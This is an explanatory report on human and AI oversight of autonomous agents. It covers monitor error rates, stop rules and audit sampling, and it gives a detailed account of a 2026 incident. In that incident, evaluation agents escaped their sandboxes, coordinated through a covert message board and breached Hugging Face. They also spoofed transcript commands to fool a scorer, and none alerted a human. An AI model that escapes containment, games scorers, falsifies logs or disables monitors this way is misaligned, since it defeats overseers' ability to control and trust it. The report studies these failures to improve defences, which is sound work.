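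A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to give its decisions in a detailed format, it failed to produce a usable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases. The software treated each failure as a block. A dashboard that showed only the number of blocked actions would have made the protection look strong, even though the monitor had given no usable answer in most cases. Ordinary software can detect this failure without a second AI by counting missing or unreadable answers.

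### What should be different about the second monitor?

The usual argument for adding a second monitor is that one with a different model, data and owner will fail in different ways. The evidence for changing the model is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between models in Google's Gemini family (0.40).

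They found much less overlap between leading models and small open ones, at 0.07. Based on their average figures, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in roughly 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. A weaker second judge can therefore sometimes catch more of the first one's errors than a stronger one would. However, the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so using one as a monitor would probably block much legitimate work.

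The case for different data seems stronger. Caper reduced both harm and false blocks by showing the same model what a command had done. Anthropic makes a related argument for combining auto mode with a monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought. A check on actions can stop a harmful command even if the agent's reasoning hides the command's purpose, and a monitor that reads the reasoning might reveal a harmful plan when the commands look ordinary. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how well the two work together.

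Giving each monitor a separate owner reduces the risk that one mistaken setting or stolen password turns off both. A separate owner may also be more willing to report bad results. But if both owners buy the same model, both monitors will have its blind spots. Agents can also turn monitors off, as two of OpenAI's agents did, so an organisation should prevent its agents from accessing the controls for at least one monitor.

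Even a well-chosen second monitor can cost more than it gains. Jing and colleagues combined three models on 1,215 requests, allowing a request only if every model in the combination approved it:

| Monitors | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Both Qwen models | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
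| All three | 0 | 502 |

Adding the larger Qwen model as a second monitor alongside the smaller one prevented 260 wrong approvals and blocked only eight more permitted requests. But the larger model did better alone than the two did together, so it would have been better to replace the smaller model than to add to it.

Adding Safeguard to the larger model stopped one more forbidden request and blocked 171 more permitted ones. That could be worthwhile if the forbidden request would have wiped a hospital's records, but not if it was a routine edit. If software sent these 172 requests to a person, that person would have to reject one and approve the rest, much like the developers who click through permission prompts.

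## What did people do with the alerts in the 2026 incidents?

People at OpenAI received three warnings about their agents before those agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and another warning eight days later. Each time, someone had to work out what the warning meant and decide whether to stop anything.

Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in which the company describes its own staff's work. OpenAI says that advisers it engaged, including CrowdStrike, validated the key findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why, but did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its safeguards.

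The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they all installed software from one shared server. Agents learned to leave each other messages on that server, and later to reach the internet through it.

| Date | What reached people at OpenAI | What they did |
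|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | No response on record |
| 27 June | An alert about a scan of the internal network | Investigated and let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert after the shared server had gone down | Rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert on record while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
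| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

### Three warnings before the breach

The May warning came from people, who noticed the behaviour two weeks after an agent in a training run posted the first known message. But on 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or didn't realise how much it mattered.

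Detection went well in June. Agents gained administrator access to the shared server on the evening of 26 June, and a security monitoring tool raised an alert about other activity by the next day. Responders traced that activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop.

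With hindsight, that was a failure of judgment. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but the staff may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. However, the agents were attacking OpenAI's own server, which was not their assigned target. The responders also seem to have missed the administrator access, since OpenAI first mentions them finding it in July.

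Staff discovered the agents' administrator access partly by luck. The agents used the shared server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July, and staff investigating the outage found an administrator account the agents had created. By then the agents had had this access for more than a week. Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident.

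The server repair was quick and competent, but it didn't address the agents' behaviour. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Leaders who understood what the agents had been doing since May might have asked whether the agents would look for another way out. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

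### The breach that Hugging Face noticed first

Early on 11 July, one of Hugging Face's servers returned internal data to an agent. That afternoon agents began running their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data.

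OpenAI's timeline lists no alerts between the restart of the tests and 19 July, although agents had regained administrator access to the shared server on 13 July. The 19 July alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. Some of the agents behind those attacks used keys that earlier agents had left on the server. If the agents hadn't attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn that its agents were involved.

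The alert came at 12:03 (all times are UTC). At 14:43 agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, and by 16:00 they controlled the machine that ran the shared server. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The alert had come early enough to prevent much of this, but the response was too slow. OpenAI doesn't say when a person first opened the alert, so it's unclear whether the delay came from waiting for someone to open it, investigating it or finding somebody who could order a stop.

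People then connected evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which no alert had done. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and that its records contained the address of OpenAI's server. Each company had only part of the evidence, and its dashboard could not have shown the rest.

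Shutting down all the models involved took even longer. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. To stop a model reliably, people need a complete list of where it is running.

### Could people trust what their screens showed?

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert that day. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used these credentials or tampered with any alert.

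An intruder with such credentials might be able to send false readings or switch off a sensor, depending on what the credentials permit. The dashboard would then show nothing unusual, and people would have no reason to investigate. An organisation can reduce this risk by sending a copy of its records to a system the agents can't reach. It can also trigger harmless test alarms to check that they appear on the screen. OpenAI says it is adding tripwires and automated tests of its controls.

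The agents did falsify another kind of record, their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had developed ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran. In one trial, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents wrote that they wanted to fool an automated scorer. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases.

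OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the investigators found the fakes in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI may be describing training runs or a different set of logs.

This could fool a monitor that judges only an agent's commands, since the listed command would look harmless. The monitor might still catch the earlier steps that set up the deception, since the agents could not hide those steps. A monitor that reads the chain of thought might do better, because these agents often wrote openly about what they were doing.

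### What METR and Redwood Research found

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part.

The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents had already worked out how to produce valid answers and could have passed by submitting them.

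This differs somewhat from OpenAI's account, in which the agents were looking for solutions. An AI model classified about 60 of 100 agents that joined at the peak as mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part or limited what they did. None tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. One of those agents wrote, "We can notify? No user." Nobody had asked these agents to watch each other or given them an obvious way to report a problem, so the result is weak evidence about an AI monitor told to watch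 other agents and report problems. But it suggests that an organisation shouldn't count on ordinary agents to report one another.

The misuse was common enough that people could have found it without checking every agent. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the number was 50,000 (an assumed figure), about 2.4% used the message board, and a random sample of 125 transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one from an agent that did. Sampling would probably have worked here, provided somebody had an AI to help read the sample, whereas it was nearly useless in the earlier example with two missed actions among 996,000.

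The agents wrote their messages as folder names, and created so many folders that the list alone ran to 14 megabytes. Simpler software that flagged an unusual number of new folders on the server might also have worked, without interpreting any of the messages.

### Why the investigators needed AI to read the transcripts

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. At one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain roughly a billion words in total, which would take one person more than 30 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

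They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI, but that the agents were often unreliable.

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding title. One analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because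 the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

That error resembles the one Anthropic tries to prevent by hiding an agent's prose from its monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have shared blind spots with the agents in the attack, because it had powered about 5% of them. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected a lie.

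People contributed most by questioning whether the evidence was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, the investigators could trace only three to an agent in that set. OpenAI found six of the 15 with a more detailed search and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. With the fuller collection, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent. They also discovered the faked transcript entries, which an earlier AI search for deception had missed.

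If people had received only an AI summary of the first set, they might never have learned about the fakes. The investigators couldn't read most of the evidence, but they could choose the questions, check passages by hand and ask for more data.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say the report marks any removals important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so they had little basis for judging the June decision. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators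 to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

### Would OpenAI's new monitor have prevented the breach?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI states this in one sentence and doesn't describe how it tested the claim.

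The claim is plausible because agents wrote explicitly about cheating and about finding each other, and this monitor would have read those thoughts. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had largely excluded this kind of research work, so covering it would have been a big improvement whatever the monitor's exact miss rate.

But OpenAI developed its current safeguards after studying the incident, and says that hindsight has made it better at finding this kind of behaviour. A test on the same incident therefore can't show how well the monitor would catch unfamiliar behaviour. A convincing test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen, as Apollo Research did with some of its attacks on Anthropic's monitor.

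A page could have arrived about two days after the agents first reached the internet and still left people a little over a day to act before the agents got into Hugging Face. If people had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, they would have started stopping the runs within six hours.

The on-call staff received the June alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. A page from the new monitor might have been more persuasive, because it could have quoted an agent's plans instead of reporting a network scan. OpenAI has also written new rules on paging staff and pausing runs. But its retrospective claim covers only whether the page would have gone out, and much depends on what staff would have decided after reading it.

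OpenAI also doesn't say how often the monitor would have paged people about harmless runs. Agents in a hacking test constantly write about breaking into things. If the monitor paged staff every night about ordinary test activity, they might start to treat its alerts the way the on-call staff treated the one in June.

OpenAI reports two other retrospective tests. Codex's auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested, but OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of runs. The filters that normally block dangerous requests would also have flagged the agents' high-risk responses in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is much weaker evidence, because such filters should flag a hacking test even if every agent stays in its sandbox.

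### A faster response in September, and a refusal in Britain

In the incident of 20 September described earlier, OpenAI's monitors flagged an agent's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person took up the alert three minutes later. In July, agents had been reaching the internet for more than eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

The improvement is large enough to be meaningful, even though the figures come from OpenAI. An AI monitor detected the problem and a person took over from it while the run was still going, roughly as intended. But the three minutes can't be compared directly with the five and a half hours in July, because starting a review is not the same as stopping an agent. OpenAI's staff were presumably also more alert to this danger two months after the Hugging Face attack.

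In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent used invented identities to press a human maintainer, someone who decides which changes a software project accepts, to accept malicious code. The maintainer stopped the agent by refusing the code.

Unlike a developer answering permission prompts, a maintainer reviews proposed changes as a normal part of the job and can leave one unanswered until it makes sense. The invented identities make the refusal more impressive, since apparent support from several people can make a change look safer than it is. But this was one attempt on one maintainer, and even if maintainers accepted such code 95% of the time, one attempt in 20 would be refused.

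Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR, as cited in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Comparing those cases with OpenAI's would require knowing whether a person or a monitor noticed first, and how long it took to stop the agent.

### What can so few incidents show?

The Hugging Face attack shows that trained staff can receive an alert, investigate it, identify its source, and still make the wrong decision. The experiments with permission prompts couldn't show this because they didn't involve security staff.

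One wrong decision isn't enough to calculate an error rate, however. The June decision would be one mistake in 50 if the on-call staff had handled 50 similar alerts that summer and rightly let the other 49 runs continue, but it may have been the only alert of its kind, which would make their error rate 100%. Stopping all 50 runs would also have interrupted 49 of them needlessly, and the teams running the tests might have started to argue with every alert.

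Hindsight makes the decision look worse as well. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, the June alert would probably have stayed in an internal log as a routine false alarm. Incidents that people stop early are less likely to lead to public reports, so the known cases probably make human review look less effective than it is. But nobody can count the harmful runs that people wrongly cleared and never looked at again. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

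The July incident also doesn't show that an AI monitor would have made a better decision in June, because no AI monitor was reading those runs in time to raise an alert. Ordinary security tools detected the network scan and the unusual account activity, and people made all the judgments. OpenAI could test whether an AI would judge better by giving it the evidence that the on-call staff had on 27 June, mixed with evidence from alerts that turned out to be harmless, and seeing which runs it would stop.

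## Which decisions should stay with people, and what should they see?

Nobody can read a million agent actions a day, but AI monitors make mistakes that somebody has to find. Most proposals for dividing the work therefore give people fewer but more consequential decisions. People might approve only actions that are far-reaching or hard to undo, watch for patterns across many agents, write the policy that the monitor applies, or audit the monitor. An organisation can do all of these at once.

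### Fewer approvals, bigger decisions

Under what Mitchell and colleagues call bounded autonomy, an organisation specifies in advance what an agent may do without approval, so that people review only the requests that need human judgment. The rule for what needs approval has to be very selective. If ten people can each properly consider 20 requests a day (an invented figure), they can handle 200, or one in 5,000 if agents take a million actions a day. "Ask before deleting anything" would probably send them too many requests. "Ask before deleting live data that has no backup" might not, but software would have to know which data has a backup and recognise a deletion, which is hard when the agent runs a routine-looking command such as "make clean".

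For work that people can undo, Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. The reviewer answers one question instead of thirty and can see how the changes fit together. Batch review does not work for payments or emails, because they have already been sent by the time the reviewer sees them.

Someone who watches for patterns looks at rates and connections, such as a jump in deletions across three departments or many agents receiving the same refusal. The flood of new folders on OpenAI's shared server in July was one such pattern. But when one agent deletes one database, there is no pattern to notice before the database is gone, so watching for patterns can't replace checking individual actions.

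Decisions about the monitor's policy have the widest reach, because each one applies to every later action. Anthropic, for example, chose to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms, and a more accurate monitor wouldn't settle that choice for every organisation. Policy mistakes also affect every later action, so before changing a rule, people can run the new version on last month's recorded actions and read the cases where the verdict changes.

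### The case for handing over more

Some practitioners would take people out of most individual decisions. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap* (2026), Steve Tidwell, a director of threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, calls a human reviewer a "systemic vulnerability" when an agent processes thousands of data points a second. In his view, the reviewer slows the work and approves it anyway, while everyone else believes somebody is checking. He wants people to audit the rules that govern agents rather than individual transactions.

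Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, says a reviewer with 10 outputs a day can read closely and object, while one with 100,000 lets everything through. In the most autonomous arrangement it describes, people set policy and review outcomes weekly or monthly.

Neither offers data, but Anthropic's experiment supports them on routine commands, since adding a tester to the monitor would hardly have raised the catch rate. A delay and a false sense of safety are serious drawbacks for so little gain.

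But monthly review would be far too slow for some failures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and lost their access within three days. Tidwell and Thoughtworks both want a way to cut off an agent immediately, and both keep some human review. Tidwell would have people approve every recommendation from a new agent, and would have an established agent ask a supervisor for new authority when it tries something unusual. Thoughtworks calls human review "misplaced when it is the only control", and few people on the other side would disagree.

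People mainly disagree about how much an organisation can specify in advance. A monitor can apply a written rule more consistently than a tired person, but it does less well with mistakes that people recognise only when they see how the agent did the job.

### Right answers from the wrong method

Passi and Singh describe such a mistake from the biology laboratory where they did their fieldwork. Scientists there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead treated one fly as the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed range and passed. The scientists noticed the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

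An agent in a SOC could do something similar by closing an alert as harmless after checking only one of the ten machines involved. If the verdict happened to be right, a dashboard that counted correct verdicts would show a success. The shortcut would cause trouble only if one of the other nine machines had an intruder.

Passi and Singh trace these failures to errors an agent can make when it turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions. A person can audit the work afterwards, monitor it as it happens, or steer the agent beforehand by limiting what it can do and explaining the task. Passi and Singh think all three practices are necessary and harder than they sound.

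The amount of text agents produce makes auditing hard. In one study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Tidwell proposes that agents store their reasoning in a tamper-proof log so that auditors can see why an agent acted. But Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The text is still worth reading, since the agents in the July attack often wrote openly about what they were doing. An auditor should check it against the record of the agents' actions.

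Monitoring adds time pressure, so Passi and Singh recommend displays with a few cues that reveal a serious problem while somebody can still act. The laboratory's lead researcher relied on a display of this kind, one simple graph, for a task about how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so two lines on the graph should alternate too. If they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong. Even a good cue won't reveal every error, and this graph would still have looked right if the agent had attached every label one video frame early or late.

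Steering an agent shifts people's effort to the start of the task. The laboratory's team argued about how much to tell the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, but a detailed prompt cost more to run, and if the scientists had put enough detail in the prompt, they would have done the hard part themselves.

Passi and Singh conclude that organisations can't leave oversight to whoever is using the agent. Employers should decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order a rerun, and should buy the product only if the vendor gives them access to its incident records. The fieldwork is good evidence that people can miss a bad method when the result is correct, but it can't show how often that happens or whether better displays would help them notice.

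### Do better displays help people find mistakes?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and followed its work on an ordinary display of steps, summaries and screenshots. Of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task involved the price of aquarium tickets, and in six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

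The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to the evidence. The third was a checklist of what the task required, together with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to say whether the agent's answer was right:

| Display | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
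|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did so badly. But the researchers used different questions for each display, so the checklist's questions may have been easier.

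The third study was a fairer test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new display with the ordinary one, balancing the questions between the two. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged 72.9% correctly with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two answers in 48.

The new design didn't help people find more errors. The published averages work out to 13 out of 24 wrong answers caught with each display. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that participants had rejected when using the ordinary display.

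The new display did make participants more confident. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. That difference only just passes the usual statistical test, so a larger study might not repeat it. Confidence also rose when they correctly rejected a wrong answer, from 3.5 to 4.2. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but with so few people that difference could be chance.

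Part of the problem may be that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from that account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A security dashboard could avoid this by taking its information from something the agent doesn't control, such as network logs or a list of the files that changed.

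In the interviews, participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions and wanted to know what it had looked for and failed to find. They also wanted a short overview with an easy way to reach the details. For an analyst, that might mean seeing the original request, what the action would change, whether anyone could reverse it, and which checks the AI skipped or couldn't complete.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts missed many more attacks after seeing a mistaken "harmless" verdict, which is a reason to try this. Doing it for every alert would use up much of the time the AI saves, so it makes most sense for the most serious alerts and a sample of the rest. Reviewers may dislike the extra step, as Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence suggesting that users dislike systems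 that discourage them from relying too much on AI.

### What happens when nobody answers?

Even an excellent display is useless when the person who should be reading it is asleep. The organisation therefore has to decide whether the agent stops by default or continues until somebody stops it.

OpenAI moved towards stopping by default after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident set out these rules in August 2026:

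| Step | Rule | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell security and research staff within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaces a concern | A goal |
| Page | Alert responders at any hour about the gravest cases, such as a breach of a critical security boundary | In use |
| Pause | Pause the activity if staff cannot conclusively show a false alarm within 30 minutes | Expected of staff |
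| Termination | End a test if nobody answers the page within a short time | In development |

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in time. OpenAI itself says only that it expects staff to pause the run. In August, a run would still have continued if no one had responded to the alert.

The rule for pausing also changes what staff have to prove. On 27 June the on-call staff confirmed that agents were misusing a shared server and still let the run continue. Under the new rule, they could have let it continue only by showing that the alert was false, which it was not. The rule only works if everyone agrees on what counts as a false alert. Someone who expects a hacking test to look alarming might still dismiss a real alert as false.

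An alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and staff could take another 30 to decide what to do, so an agent might keep working for an hour after the monitor first detects a problem. That would have been fast enough in the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. The agents didn't breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours later. But an hour would be too long for a theft that takes five minutes. In that case, it would be safer to pause the agent before asking staff, as OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can.

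A stop rule also needs a working stop mechanism. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. In November the company announced a new one, *Control Room*, which stops model output within 35 seconds of a decision.

As Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), each research job has an ID. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that ID still has permission. To stop the job, a person or an AI monitor withdraws the permission. There is a 35-second delay because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions to handle the number of requests. Any job that runs agents also needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

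OpenAI can now stop a job without waiting for a person. A running model was overlooked in July, and the company's central record of jobs should make that less likely to happen again. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company constantly checks for models running outside the system.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that the research process may keep running, though without further output from the model. A program that an agent had already launched might therefore keep running too, and responders would have to find it separately.

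### What does a needless stop cost?

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better default when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If one alert in six is real, stopping a job on every alert is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by a justified stop is more than five times the harm caused by a needless one. That threshold is much lower than in the earlier example, which had 480 false alarms for every real detection. A company therefore needs to know how many of its alerts are false to choose sensibly. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts, so outsiders can't tell how much disruption its caution causes. The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the model output it covers, according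 to The Next Web.

Stopping by default disrupts work only when people don't answer an alert in time. Suppose a team gets seven false alarms a day and clears 90% of them before the deadline. The remaining 10% would cause about five needless stops a week. With another person on call, the team might clear 98%, which would leave about one. Managers can therefore see the effect of being one person short. If systems continue by default, the shortage does no harm until a real alert goes unanswered, so it's tempting to leave the position unfilled.

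The harm from stopping a system also depends on what it is doing. A training run can usually resume from a saved copy, so a pause mostly wastes time. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave both the old system and the new one unusable. It would be better there to let the agent finish the current step and block any new ones. If an agent defends a network, an attacker who learned how to trigger false alarms could use the stop rule to switch it off.

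OpenAI has largely adopted stopping by default. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the system refuses all requests for model output until Control Room recovers. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models in November and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. That seems right for a laboratory, where an outage delays experiments. A hospital that relied on AI for urgent work would probably need a manual backup before it could accept the same rule.

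### How much can an audit show?

An organisation can also have people audit the monitor by checking a random sample of the actions it allowed. If a share *s* of all allowed actions is dangerous, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ

If a share *s* of the allowed actions is dangerous, the chance that *n* checks find none of them falls to 5% when *s* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean checks, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/*n* of the allowed actions are dangerous. For 1,000 checks, the limit is 0.3%.

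In the example with a million actions a day, 0.3% of the allowed actions is almost 3,000. Only two were dangerous, but the auditor could not tell whether there were two or 3,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two, people would have to check about 773,000 actions, which would take more than 2,100 hours every day at ten seconds each.

The limit of 3/*n* applies to the share of allowed actions that are dangerous, not to the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor allows. Only two in a million allowed actions were dangerous, but the monitor missed two of the ten dangerous actions that occurred. Because dangerous actions are rare, a sample of allowed actions can contain few or none even when the monitor is mediocre.

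Planted test cases solve this problem. The auditor knows every planted action is dangerous, so the same arithmetic gives the miss rate directly. If the monitor catches all of 300 planted cases, it probably misses fewer than 1% of cases like those, though it may miss more of the kinds nobody thought to plant. The auditor also has to make sure a planted command can't run even if the monitor allows it.

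Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors for human reviewers too. Anyone who missed one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and managers might use the results to punish people. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted cases and pay less attention to the rest.

Tidwell plants bait for the agents themselves, such as fake design documents that no legitimate task requires. An agent that opens one sets off an alarm. If the bait has no legitimate use, there should be few false alarms. However, an agent can do a lot of damage without opening any bait.

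Auditors can also sample more heavily where a miss is more likely or would do more harm. Suppose 10,000 of each day's allowed actions are deletions on live systems, payments or permission changes, and one of the two daily misses is among them (both figures are invented). If people check 1,000 of those 10,000 every day, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one miss within a month. If they spread the 1,000 daily checks over all the allowed actions, the chance is about 6%.

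To estimate the total number of misses from such a sample, the auditor has to count each miss as ten if it comes from a group where one action in ten was checked. The auditor should still check some apparently harmless actions, because the sorting by risk may be wrong. For example, when the three agents each deleted what looked like a spare copy of a file, each deletion would have seemed low-risk.

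An AI can check far more cases than people can. In the million-action example, a random 5% sample like OpenAI's would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 60 misses in a month, though the AI would still have to recognise it.

### Do people lose the ability to step in?

All these arrangements leave people with the rare and difficult cases. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation prepares people worst for these cases. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more a system can do by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is going on when it fails.

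An analyst in a security operations center might once have learned what normal activity looks like by working through hundreds of routine alerts. If an AI closes those alerts, new analysts start with the unusual ones. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about learners like these, who may never gain the knowledge they need to judge an AI's work.

Mitchell and colleagues cite recent research that links heavy use of AI to fading skills, weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. One of those studies found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it doesn't show that a security analyst would miss an intruder. Yu and colleagues studied code reviewers, whose work is closer to an analyst's, but better code might explain part of the rise in their approval rate. A loss of skill is plausible and fits what Bainbridge described, but none of this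 evidence shows how large it would be in a security team.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mistakes would then be even harder to notice. The researchers present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

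One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions that someone is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people's habits to keep up. Experienced Claude Code users do seem to interrupt their agents more often, which gives the objection some force. But interrupting an agent during familiar work is different from taking over in a crisis the analyst has never faced.

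Another objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. OpenAI's incidents in July and September make it hard to justify any plan that relies on such agents soon.

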